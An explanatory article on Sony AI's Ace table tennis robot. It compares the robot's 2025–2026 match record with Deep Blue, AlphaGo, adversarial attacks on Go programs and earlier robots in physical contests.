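# Sony AI's Ace table tennis robot and the comparison with Deep Blue and AlphaGo

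## Ace and the claim that it follows Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Ace is a table tennis robot that plays against people under competition rules. Sony AI, a research division of Sony, built it from an arm with eight joints, a racket and twelve high-speed cameras around the court. In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against experienced amateurs and lost both of its matches against professionals. By April 2026 it had beaten several professionals.

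Sony AI published the 2025 results in the journal *Nature* in April 2026 and presented the robot as the latest in a series of machines that have beaten people at games. Earlier machines in the series include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a champion of the board game Go in 2016. Sony AI and much of the press treated Ace's wins as an advance because they came in a fast physical sport.

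### The game and the terms

A table tennis match consists of rallies, and each rally begins with a serve. The server rests the ball on the open palm of the free hand and throws it up almost vertically, under Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2024), and then strikes it. Ace has only one arm, so a cup on the robot holds the ball and the same arm handles both the toss and the stroke. The rally lasts until one side wins the point or the umpire calls a let, which is the term in ITTF's *The Laws of Table Tennis* for a rally that does not count. (The ITTF is the International Table Tennis Federation, the sport's governing body.)

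According to the laws reproduced by TableTennis365, a match is the best of any odd number of games, and the first player to 11 points wins a game, except that from 10–10 a player needs a two-point lead. In April 2025, Ace played best-of-three matches against amateurs and best-of-five matches against professionals. It lost both of its matches against professionals, winning one of the seven games. Bezmalinović's report for the German technology site heise, *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, incorrectly credited Ace with one win in seven matches against professionals that month, apparently confusing games with matches.

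Accounts of Ace describe its human opponents as either elite players or professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the journal's press summary, defines elite players as people with over ten years of active experience who train for 20 hours a week on average. An elite player in this sense is a very good amateur, not a world-class player. The two professionals were active in the Japanese professional league. According to the summary, the matches followed that league's rules, while Sony AI says they followed the ITTF's.

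Much of the difficulty of table tennis comes from spin. Brushing the racket across the ball makes it rotate, which bends its path through the air and changes how it bounces off the table. Topspin makes the ball dip and then kick forward, while backspin makes it float and stay low. Spin also changes how the ball comes off the opponent's racket, so an opponent who misreads it will angle the racket wrongly and hit the ball into the net or past the end of the table. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* website lists ball speeds above 20 metres per second and spin above 160 revolutions per second, or about 1,000 radians per second.

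At that speed, a ball would cover the 2.74-metre length of the table in about 140 milliseconds, ignoring air drag. Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it. *Inside Project Ace* (2026), a Sony AI blog post, reports a latency of 20.2 milliseconds for the robot and roughly 230 milliseconds for elite human players. A person who began to react only after seeing the ball leave the opponent's racket would often be too late. Players gain time by standing back from the table and by reading the opponent's stroke.

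Ace learned to play rallies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Training produces a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into movement commands. Ace's policy was trained in a computer simulation of the ball, the table and the arm, and Sony AI then ran it on the real robot without further training. In *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, a report for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2026) quotes Peter Dürr, who leads the project, as saying, "There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis."

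### The project from 2020

Robots have played table tennis since 1983, when the engineer John Billingsley helped to start robot contests with a paper called "Robot Ping-Pong". Researchers have since built hundreds of designs, most of which avoided the hard parts of the game. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026), an article for The Conversation, gives the example of Forpheus, a robot from the Japanese company Omron, and describes systems that used ball launchers, limited the movement or ignored spin.

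Sony founded Sony AI on 1 April 2020, and the table tennis robot was among the division's first projects, according to Sony AI's (2026) press release on Ace. Michael Spranger, the division's president, remembers starting with no staff and no office. Dürr was the first person he recruited for the project. The robot began by juggling a ball, then played cooperative rallies in which a person helped to keep the ball in play, and then competed against increasingly strong opponents. Early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses, which the team phased out as it validated the robot and obtained safety certification. One opponent, the table tennis coach Yamato Kawamata, has been playing against Ace since late 2023.

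The evaluation behind the *Nature* paper took place in April 2025, with five elite players, two professionals and licensed umpires from the Japanese table tennis association. Work on the robot continued while the paper was under review. In Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), a post from June, the team says it had set itself the deadline of beating a professionally ranked player by the time the 2025 results became public. More matches followed in December 2025 and between February and April 2026. By publication, the robot in the paper was a year old and Sony AI had a better one. Some statements from the week of publication describe the 2025 robot and others describe its successor, and it is not always clear which.

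### How Sony AI and the press made the comparison

The paper appeared on 22 April 2026, and Sony AI issued its press release and blog post the same day. In the release, Sony AI called Ace the first robot to achieve "human, expert-level play in a commonly played competitive sport in the physical world". The release does not name Deep Blue or AlphaGo but refers to them through their games, describing AI as superhuman in digital domains "from chess to Go to complex video games" and the physical world as the remaining challenge.

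In its blog post, Sony AI lists Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, AlphaGo in 2016, and GT Sophy, which reached superhuman control of cars in the video game Gran Turismo in 2022, and says Ace "continues that lineage". Two of these four systems, GT Sophy and Ace, are Sony AI's own. The post dates Deep Blue's win to 1998, but it took place in 1997. The same wrong year appears in a quotation from Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist.

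In the post, Stone says Ace "takes its place in a series of AI landmarks" but does not name the others. Stone mentions Deep Blue to make a point about timing, saying that IBM had the right computing power at the right moment and Sony AI had the right team, hardware and innovations. In *Sights on AI*, an earlier Sony AI interview, Stone described AlphaGo and programs that play Atari games as landmarks in reinforcement learning, then went on to GT Sophy. Those systems all use reinforcement learning, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of chess positions, so a list that starts with Deep Blue can only be a list of famous contests with people.

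The claim to be first is also broader in the publicity than in the paper. According to Notebookcheck's *AI breakthrough*, the researchers say in the paper that Ace is, to their knowledge, the first autonomous real-world system that can compete with elite table tennis players. The press release adds professional players and extends the claim from table tennis to every commonly played competitive sport. Stone's version in the blog post covers "any sport".

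News agencies mostly repeated these statements with attribution. O'Brien attributed the "first time" claim to Sony and described AI researchers moving from board games to video games as benchmarks, with the physical world as "the gold standard for robot makers". Dunham, for Reuters, attributed the claim to the project leader and noted that AI had already excelled at chess, Go and complex video games. Both reporters wrote that Ace "sometimes" defeats its opponents.

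Other outlets compared Ace with Deep Blue more strongly. In heise's report, Bezmalinović attributed the comparison to Stone, gave the correct year, and took it to mean that Sony had achieved a similar breakthrough for AI in the physical world. In *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'*, Griffiths (2026) wrote for GB News that Ace's creators believe the feat stands alongside Deep Blue's win and DeepMind's win at Go. Sony AI's *Advancing AI* (2026) collects headlines, including one from the Financial Times with the word "milestone" and one from New Scientist about a robot "on track to becoming world champion".

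Walia, who lectures in engineering at Nottingham Trent University, argued that Deep Blue and AlphaGo confirmed AI can become superhuman when it has clear rules and enough data, but that both won in "controlled, digital environments". In Walia's view, Ace matters because it had to cope with noise and uncertainty that board games do not contain.

Two outlets were less enthusiastic about the comparison. ScienceAlert called Ace a major breakthrough in robotics but added that it is not yet as good at table tennis as AlphaGo and Deep Blue were at their own games. Notebookcheck judged the comparison with Deep Blue "somewhat far-fetched" though "not entirely unfounded", on the grounds that table tennis is far harder for machines than board games or simulations.

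### Four claims in one comparison

Anyone who places Ace after Deep Blue and AlphaGo is making several claims at once. They call for different evidence, and some could be true while others are false:

- Ace was the first machine to reach expert level in a physical sport.
- Ace is better than expert human players.
- Physical sport is a new kind of domain for AI.
- The result opens up wider uses for robots.

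Ace's claim to be first looks good within table tennis. Sony AI writes in its press release that most earlier robots only rallied cooperatively and that none got past amateur level in competition. According to Nature Asia's summary, too, researchers often tested earlier robots against beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment and non-standard rules. The claim about all sports is harder to support, because it needs a survey of machines in other sports, and neither the press release nor the blog post contains one. It also depends on how the claim is worded. O'Brien mentions that on 19 April 2026, three days before the paper came out, a humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon for robots ran faster than the human world record. Ace played its first matches a year before that race, but running is one of the most common competitive sports. Unlike a table tennis player, though, a runner does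 not have to answer an opponent's shots. If Ace's result is special because it faced a live opponent, the claim should include that condition.

Ace is better than some expert players but not all of them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat a champion, but in April 2026 Sony AI did not claim that Ace had done so. Stone said, "Some people are still better than this system," and saw room for improvement in both the hardware and the strategy. Dürr told Dunham that Ace reads spin and reacts at a superhuman level, but that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, which the team was still working on. In June, a Sony AI post made a bolder claim, describing Ace as "consistently outperforming professional players". The same post quotes an estimate from Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to the robot, that it could rank in the top ten among women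 and around 50th among men, which would still leave dozens of players ranked above it.

Spranger told O'Brien that it would be "very easy" to build a superhuman table tennis robot that sucked in the ball and shot it out faster than anyone could return it. The team instead wanted a robot with roughly human speed and reach, which would have to win by playing the game. Billingsley, now retired, wrote to the Associated Press that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but he thought Sony's all-seeing cameras left a two-eyed human little chance, and he described the approach as "sledgehammer techniques".

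The idea that physical sport is a new kind of domain is the most fully argued. In the blog post, Stone sorts the earlier successes by type: chess was a symbolic task, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were language or pattern tasks, and GT Sophy's racing was control in a virtual world. In Dunham's report, Dürr says that sport adds fast and precise play against an adversary, near obstacles and at the edge of human reaction time. Spranger told O'Brien that factory robots are already very fast but are "doing the same trajectory over and over again", and sees the advance as being fast when the situation keeps changing.

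However, Ace learned its strokes in simulation, which is as digital an environment as GT Sophy's racetrack. The advance may therefore lie less in the learning than in the cameras, arm and physics models that let a simulated skill work on a real table. Sony AI partly concedes this when it writes that the contribution is the integration of these elements and not any one of them. If this is right, Ace would be as much a milestone in engineering as in AI, and less like AlphaGo than the list implies.

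Statements about wider uses differ mainly in confidence. Stone says in the press release that expert-level AI under such conditions "opens the door to an entirely new class of real-world applications". Dürr told Dunham only that Ace's success "suggests" similar techniques could work in manufacturing, service robotics, entertainment and safety-critical settings. The blog post adds assistive robotics and rehabilitation, while Walia mentions homes, hospitals and construction sites, as well as industrial robots that could work beside people without safety barriers. O'Brien observes that it is not hard to imagine such hardware in war. Stone also compares the project to the Apollo programme, which is a more modest comparison than the one with Deep Blue because the value would come from technologies developed along the way, not from immediate products. These are all forecasts, and the evidence for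 them so far is a set of table tennis matches by a robot that, according to Notebookcheck, Sony designed exclusively for the sport.

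## What earlier contests between machines and people established

Sony AI and the press most often name Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Ace's predecessors. The two machines played different games using different methods, and the significance of each win became clear only after years of further play. Other machines had already competed against people in races and ball games, and their results help determine whether Ace was first.

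### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Chess programs like Deep Blue choose a move by looking ahead, using a procedure called minimax. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. Few branches reach the end of the game, so the program scores the position at the tip of each branch with an evaluation function, a formula that accounts for factors such as material, king safety and pawn placement. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will pick its best move.

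The tree of possible moves grows quickly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position and about 80 moves for a game. With 35 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means about 1.5 million sequences, and looking six moves ahead means about 1.8 billion. Alpha–beta pruning reduces the work. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it drops that move and ignores the remaining replies.

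IBM built special hardware for Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the machine's success to several factors, including a chess search engine on a single chip, a massively parallel system, a complex evaluation function and a strong emphasis on search extensions, which look further ahead along critical lines such as a series of checks. The 1997 machine had 480 of the chips and typically examined 100 to 200 million positions per second. Its engineers wrote the evaluation function and, with advice from grandmasters, adjusted it largely by hand, so Deep Blue did not learn to play in the way that AlphaGo and Ace did.

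Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament time limits. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine for a rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. He lost the deciding game in 19 moves and little more than an hour, which gave Deep Blue the match 3½–2½.

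Deep Blue won the 1997 match by a thin margin. Over the twelve games of both matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points and Deep Blue 5½, although the 1997 machine was stronger than the one he had beaten in 1996. Kasparov also objected that IBM's team could study his whole career, while he had seen none of the upgraded machine's games. IBM declined a third match and retired Deep Blue, so nobody found out whether it would have won again.

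Matches involving other programs suggest that machines became reliably better than people at chess around 2006, about nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 2002 and 2003, three matches between leading grandmasters and programs running on commercially available computers were drawn. Programs won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when they beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in the last major match of this kind. A chess program on a phone can now beat the strongest players in the world.

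### AlphaGo and the Go champions

Deep Blue's method did not carry over to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. Silver and colleagues give about 250 legal moves for a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences. Evaluating a position is even harder, because all the stones are alike, which leaves no equivalent of counting pieces in chess, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight many moves away.

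*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, sorts Go programs by method. Chess-style programs, such as GNU Go, reached medium amateur level with hand-coded rules of thumb. MoGo and Crazy Stone reached strong amateur level with Monte Carlo tree search. These programs evaluate a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it, and they spend most of their time on the moves that turn out well. AlphaGo kept this kind of search and added neural networks to guide it.

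One of these, the policy network, gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from games by human players on an online Go server, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of games.

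A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete games, the network memorised how particular games had ended and did much worse on positions it had not seen, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. To address this, DeepMind had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each.

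AlphaGo chooses a move by running many simulations from the current position. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the move has been visited. AlphaGo therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, and the bonus shrinks as visits add up. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it with the value network, plays a fast game from there to the end, and averages the two results. DeepMind also tested each score alone, and the equal mixture won at least 95% of games against the alternatives. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often.

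Silver and colleagues report that in its first match against a professional, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and made up for this by selecting positions better and judging them more precisely. Deep Blue also relied on a handcrafted evaluation function, they write, while AlphaGo's networks learned by general-purpose methods. AlphaGo still relied a good deal on human play. The policy network trained only on human moves guided the search better than the stronger version trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

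AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in a formal match in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until the paper came out in January 2016.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. He had won 18 world titles, and Google DeepMind says he was widely considered the greatest player of the decade. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, and the company says over 200 million people watched.

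The best-known move of the match is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge that some commentators first took for a mistake. Google calculated that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, for which Google gives the same odds, and it led to his only win. These odds measure how unusual a move would be for a person, not how good it is. By that measure, Lee's move was as far outside normal human play as move 37, which people often cite as evidence that AlphaGo had gone beyond human play.

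In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, though it won the first game by only half a point. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that a version called AlphaGo Master had also beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games that January. The same paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using four of Google's AI chips where the older program had used 48. A larger version, trained for about 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

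DeepMind then generalised the method with AlphaZero, which played chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, and its successor MuZero, which learned to play without knowing the rules in advance. Lee retired in November 2019 and called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### How weak play beat strong Go programs

People later defeated programs of this kind with a strategy that nobody had noticed in years of professional use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by a method like AlphaZero's. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of its games against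 KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps somewhat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on expensive home hardware.

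People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players repeated the attack against several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

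The weakness has also been hard to repair. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but none of the three held against newly trained attackers. One new attacker beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even though KataGo was searching far more than it needs to play at superhuman level. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the version of KataGo from the nine rounds, beat that version in 81% of games.

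Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter certain situations and so never learn to judge them.

Go programs remain far ahead of people in ordinary play, but these results limit what a win over a champion can establish. A machine that beats champions has shown that it can handle good play, but it may still fail against bad play of a kind it has never faced. Wang and colleagues had expected such a weakness to be especially hard to find in Go programs, because they play so far above human level and train against an opponent that is trying to win.

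### What made the wins milestones

Kasparov and Lee were at or near the top of their game when they played Deep Blue and AlphaGo, under conditions close to those of human tournaments. The machines did not need bodies, because an assistant sat at the board and made their moves. Kasparov complained about preparation, but otherwise it was easy to say what each side had achieved.

It became clear only later that the results would last. Deep Blue never played again, so the evidence in chess came from other programs. In Go, it came from AlphaGo itself, which won 60 straight games online and three against Ke Jie within 14 months of the Lee match.

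AlphaGo's methods spread further than Deep Blue's. Silver and colleagues note that search with alpha–beta pruning, which Deep Blue used, had also produced superhuman play in checkers and Othello but was ineffective in Go, and Deep Blue's chips could play only chess. AlphaZero and MuZero built on AlphaGo's combination of learned networks and search. AlphaGo is therefore the stronger precedent for hoping that a win at a game will lead to something else, while Deep Blue is better described as the end of a long project in computer chess.

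Ace's matches up to April 2026 most resemble AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui. Ace had also beaten professionals below the very top, in matches that its developer arranged and later announced. AlphaGo played a public match against a much stronger player less than two months after its private win over Fan Hui was announced. Without that public match, the win over Fan Hui would probably have remained a technical result known mainly to researchers and Go players.

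### Robot football and simulated racing

The idea that sport should follow chess as a test for AI is about as old as Deep Blue's win. RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, was first held in Nagoya in August 1997, three months after the New York match. Its founders, led by the Japanese researcher Hiroaki Kitano, proposed football as the successor to chess. A chess position stays still while the players think, and both can see all of it. In football the situation changes all the time, and each robot has to act at once on partial information from its sensors while cooperating with its teammates. The founders' goal was for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup winners under the official rules by the middle of the 21st century.

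RoboCup is still a long way from this goal. Opposing teams can interfere with each other by intercepting passes and blocking shots, but the official matches are between robots, so they provide no earlier example of a machine beating expert human players.

When Sony AI describes physical sport as the challenge that remains after board games, it is repeating the case that Kitano and his colleagues made for RoboCup almost thirty years earlier. Kitano was the founding president of the RoboCup Federation and later the first chief executive of Sony AI, and he co-wrote the *Nature* paper on Ace. Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, is also a former president of the federation. These links are not evidence that Kitano designed any part of the robot, since an author list does not show who did what, and Dürr leads the Ace project.

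GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing program, has beaten leading human players of Gran Turismo. In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of Japan's best drivers by 86 points to 70, but after more training it won a second event in October by 104 to 52. The human drivers could block GT Sophy's cars, follow in their slipstream or force them off their preferred line, and GT Sophy had to handle this while avoiding penalties for causing collisions.

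Opponents could therefore interfere with GT Sophy about as much as racing drivers ever do, but the races did not take place in the physical world. The game gave the program exact data on its surroundings, so it did not have to locate the other cars from camera images. It also trained and competed in the same simulation, so it never had to learn how a real tyre behaves.

### Physical contests before Ace

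A machine in a physical contest has to carry out its move as well as choose it. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* that a robot may therefore do better with a less ambitious shot if it is unsure of executing the best one. Their robot, built at Google DeepMind, is among several machines with some claim to have preceded Ace. The strength of each claim depends largely on how far an opponent could interfere with the machine's play.

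In a running race, an opponent can do very little to affect a runner's performance. The humanoid robot that ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 faster than the human world record beat a time set in another race. It was also much faster than the previous year's winning robot, which took about two hours and 40 minutes. The race is good evidence of what robot legs and motors can do, but weak evidence of how well a robot can respond to an adversary.

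In 2020 a group from Korea University and the Technical University of Berlin reported that their curling robot, Curly, had won three of four matches against expert Korean teams. Opponents could knock its stones away or place guards in front of the target, and the robot had to adjust to ice that changed during play. Curling is an Olympic sport with a large amateur following, so Curly is a possible counterexample to the claim that Ace was the first robot to reach expert level in a commonly played competitive sport. The usual reply would be that curling is slow, since players take turns, nobody can disturb a throw, and the robot has time to calculate before it releases the stone.

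Machines have also beaten human champions at drone racing, a fast sport. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel published results for Swift, a small racing drone that flew itself using only its onboard sensors and computer. Swift raced three human pilots, including Alex Vanover, a former world champion of the Drone Racing League, and won 15 of 25 races. In April 2025, the month of Ace's first formal evaluation, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including three former champions of the same league.

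Swift and its human opponent flew the same course at the same time, and Swift lost some races because the two drones collided. But Swift had learned only to complete the course as fast as possible. It took no account of its opponent's position, and flew the same way whether it was well ahead or behind. The gates, their order and the shortest way through them also stayed the same from one race to the next.

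The Zurich researchers had already claimed the first world-champion-level performance by an autonomous mobile robot in a real-world competitive sport, so the wording of Sony AI's claim matters. The phrase "commonly played" in the press release arguably excludes drone racing, which few people take part in. Stone's broader phrase, "any sport", is hard to defend unless drone racing is not a sport. Swift's opponents had also won more prestigious titles than the two league professionals who beat Ace in April 2025.

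In table tennis, every shot presents the robot with a new combination of speed, spin and placement, and a good opponent chooses the combination that the robot handles worst. Earlier table tennis robots faced this problem only in a reduced form. The contests that Billingsley started in the 1980s put robots against other robots, on a table about a third of the normal width. One robot could make play difficult for the other, but only within tight limits, and the results did not measure strength against expert human players. Omron built Forpheus, which does play people, as a coach. Its human partner can hit any shot, but the robot is designed to return the ball where the partner can reach it and keep the rally going.

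DeepMind's robot was the first of these machines to play full competitive games against a range of strangers. It was an industrial arm on rails that let it move four metres from side to side and two metres forward and back. Cameras recorded the ball 125 times a second, and a separate motion-capture system followed the opponent's paddle. The control software had two levels. The lower level consisted of 17 small networks, each with its own skill, such as a fast backhand or a return of a serve with backspin. Each time the opponent hit the ball, the higher level picked one of these skills based on the incoming ball, the past success of each skill and the opponent's performance so far.

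DeepMind trained the robot's skills in simulation, using situations taken from real play. The researchers began with 40 minutes of table tennis between people and some balls from a launcher, and trained the robot to return those shots. They then let people play against it, added the new shots to the collection and trained it again. For rallies, they ran this cycle seven times in three months, with more than 50 opponents. The robot was still improving when they stopped.

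A professional coach sorted volunteers by ability, and 29 of them each played a three-game match against the robot. The robot won 13 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players. It lost to all the advanced players, winning 34% of the points in those matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe this as solid amateur level, and claim to have been first only at that level.

Even this result came from matches played under modified rules. The human player always served because the robot could not, and neither side could win or lose a point until the robot had returned the serve. A point did not count if the robot's safety system stopped it or if the ball went higher than the cameras could see. The human players also had to use a paddle fitted with lights for the motion-capture system and with a type of rubber that many of them were not used to.

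The robot won its first game against every beginner and intermediate player. From the second game on, skilled opponents discovered that it struggled with backspin. Its return rate fell to 50% against moderate backspin and to zero as the spin increased. Players who mentioned backspin when the researchers asked about their tactics were significantly more likely to have won. The robot also adjusted, raising or lowering its preference for each skill after every shot, and its results against intermediate players recovered somewhat in the third game.

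People beat DeepMind's robot much as they beat KataGo, by finding something it handled badly. The Go players needed a specially trained program to show them the weakness, while DeepMind's opponents needed only a game or two to find one. The Go programs were otherwise far above human level, but DeepMind's robot played like an average club player with an obvious weakness. A table tennis robot has to be free of such weaknesses to beat professionals, who will look for them from the first few points.

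Ace's wins over elite players in April 2025 therefore went well beyond anything DeepMind's robot had achieved, and they came before the humanoid robots that now play competitively, as in *From Hitter to Player* (2026). Based on the contests described here, Ace has a good claim to be the first robot to beat expert people in a fast physical sport in which the opponent decides, shot by shot, what the robot has to do next. If the sport need not be fast, Curly has a claim from 2020. If the opponent need not control what the robot does next, so does Swift, which beat champions three years before Sony AI announced Ace's result. If the contest need not be physical, GT Sophy, also from Sony AI, came first. The claim in the *Nature* paper covers only elite-level table tennis, so it needs none of these conditions.

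## Ace's match record from April 2025 to April 2026

Sony AI has published results from three rounds of Ace's matches. In April 2025, Ace did about as well as elite players but lost to both professionals it played. In December 2025, it beat one professional and lost to another. Between February and April 2026, it won 17 of 24 matches against eight professionals, winning 13 of 14 against women and 4 of 10 against men.

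### April 2025

Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, lists five elite players for this round: Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. All five had played in national tournaments, according to JST's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026). At least one, Akagawa, had faced the robot before.

Ace won three of the five best-of-three matches but only seven of the 13 games. Those totals mean that it won one match 2–0 and two 2–1, and lost one 2–1 and one 2–0. Sony AI reports that Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve, while the five players together scored eight from theirs.

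Nature Asia names the two professionals as Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Sone was the most valuable player in the men's T.League, Japan's professional league, for the second half of the 2021–22 season. JST and SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* both report that Ace won one of the seven games, so it must have lost one of these best-of-five matches 3–1 and the other 3–0.

The title of the *Nature* paper says Ace was "outplaying" elite players. A margin of seven games to six is weak evidence for that claim, and the later rounds support it better than the paper's data.

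### December 2025

According to the press release, Ace played two elite players and two professionals in December, all new opponents, and beat everyone except one of the professionals. Dunham reported that the professional who lost was Mayuka Taira, who reached the women's singles final at the 2019 US Open. The project website lists only one other professional for that round, Kazuhiro Yoshimura, so he must be the one who beat Ace. The release gives no scores.

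The published record also leaves out some matches. The website lists two more elite players for the December tournament, Saeki and Rui Takenaka. Both had faced Ace before, so they do not count as new opponents, and the release does not report how they did. Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, according to Dunham, and the website says that Sasaki came back for multiple matches after April. Ace's overall record against elite players could therefore be better or worse than the published one.

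Ace won a game against a professional player in April 2025 and its first match against one in December. In its June 2026 post, Sony AI calls the December match a game, saying that it "won our first game against a professional player".

### February to April 2026

The June post gives the score of every game in nine sessions with eight professionals, one of whom, Shiomi, played on two days. It also gives Ace's win rate for each session, but no totals. The table below adds up the scores, with Ace's figure first. An asterisk marks the sessions that Sony AI calls internal assessments. Men and women have separate world rankings.

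| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches | Games | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February* | 195 (2017) | none | 3–0 | 6–0 | 66–41 |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February* | 32 (2018) | none | 3–1 | 7–3 | 103–72 |
| Ono (man) | 4 March* | 296 (2025) | 357 | 0–3 | 0–6 | 39–66 |
| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March* | 32 (2018) | none | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–23 |
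| Okano (man) | 18 March* | 179 (2026) | 193 | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–13 |
| Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13 (2022) | 26 | 3–0 | 6–1 | 72–34 |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99 (2017) | none | 1–2 | 3–4 | 65–54 |
| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211 (2026) | 223 | 1–1 | 3–2 | 48–45 |
| Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5 (2017) | 31 | 2–0 | 4–0 | 44–19 |
| **Total** | | | | **17–7** | **37–16** | **525–367** |

(The Igarashi in this table is not Miyuki Igarashi, the elite player from April 2025.)

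Ace won at least one match against every opponent except Ono, and most of its matches against five of the eight. Ono won all six of his games, although he had the lowest ranking in the table. Two weeks later, Ace beat Okano, who ranked more than 150 places higher than Ono, conceding only 13 points in four games. Ace may have improved in those two weeks, or Ono's style may have been effective against it. Rankings were a poor predictor of Ace's results against men.

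When the *Nature* paper came out on 22 April, the press release mentioned only the three professionals Ace had played on 25 March. It said correctly that Ace had beaten each of them at least once, but omitted that Ace had lost three of the eight matches. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reported that Ace had won three matches against professionals in March, when Ace had won five on 25 March alone. The release also did not mention the internal sessions, including Ace's 3–0 defeat by Ono seven weeks earlier. Sony AI published that result in June.

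### From points to matches

Table tennis scoring turns a modest advantage in points into a large one in matches. Against the four women, Ace won 64% of the points, 87% of the games and 93% of the matches.

Simple arithmetic gives much the same pattern. In these matches the first side to reach 11 points won the game, even from 10–10, so each game was a best of 21 points. If Ace wins each point with a probability of 0.635, regardless of what came before, it wins about 90% of games. A side that wins each game with probability *p* wins a best-of-three match with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is about 97% when *p* is 0.9. Ace could therefore have a record of 13 wins in 14 even though the women won more than a third of the points.

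The same calculation overestimates Ace's results against the men. Ace won 52% of the points against them, which predicts wins in about 63% of matches, but it won only 40%. Many of its points came in one-sided games that it would have won anyway. It beat Okano by 44 points to 13 and won its opening match against Ryuzaki by 22 to 5. Ryuzaki won the next two matches, although Ace scored 11 more points than he did across the three. Players aim to win matches rather than points, but the 40% win rate may still slightly understate how well Ace played against the men.

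### Umpires and scoring rules

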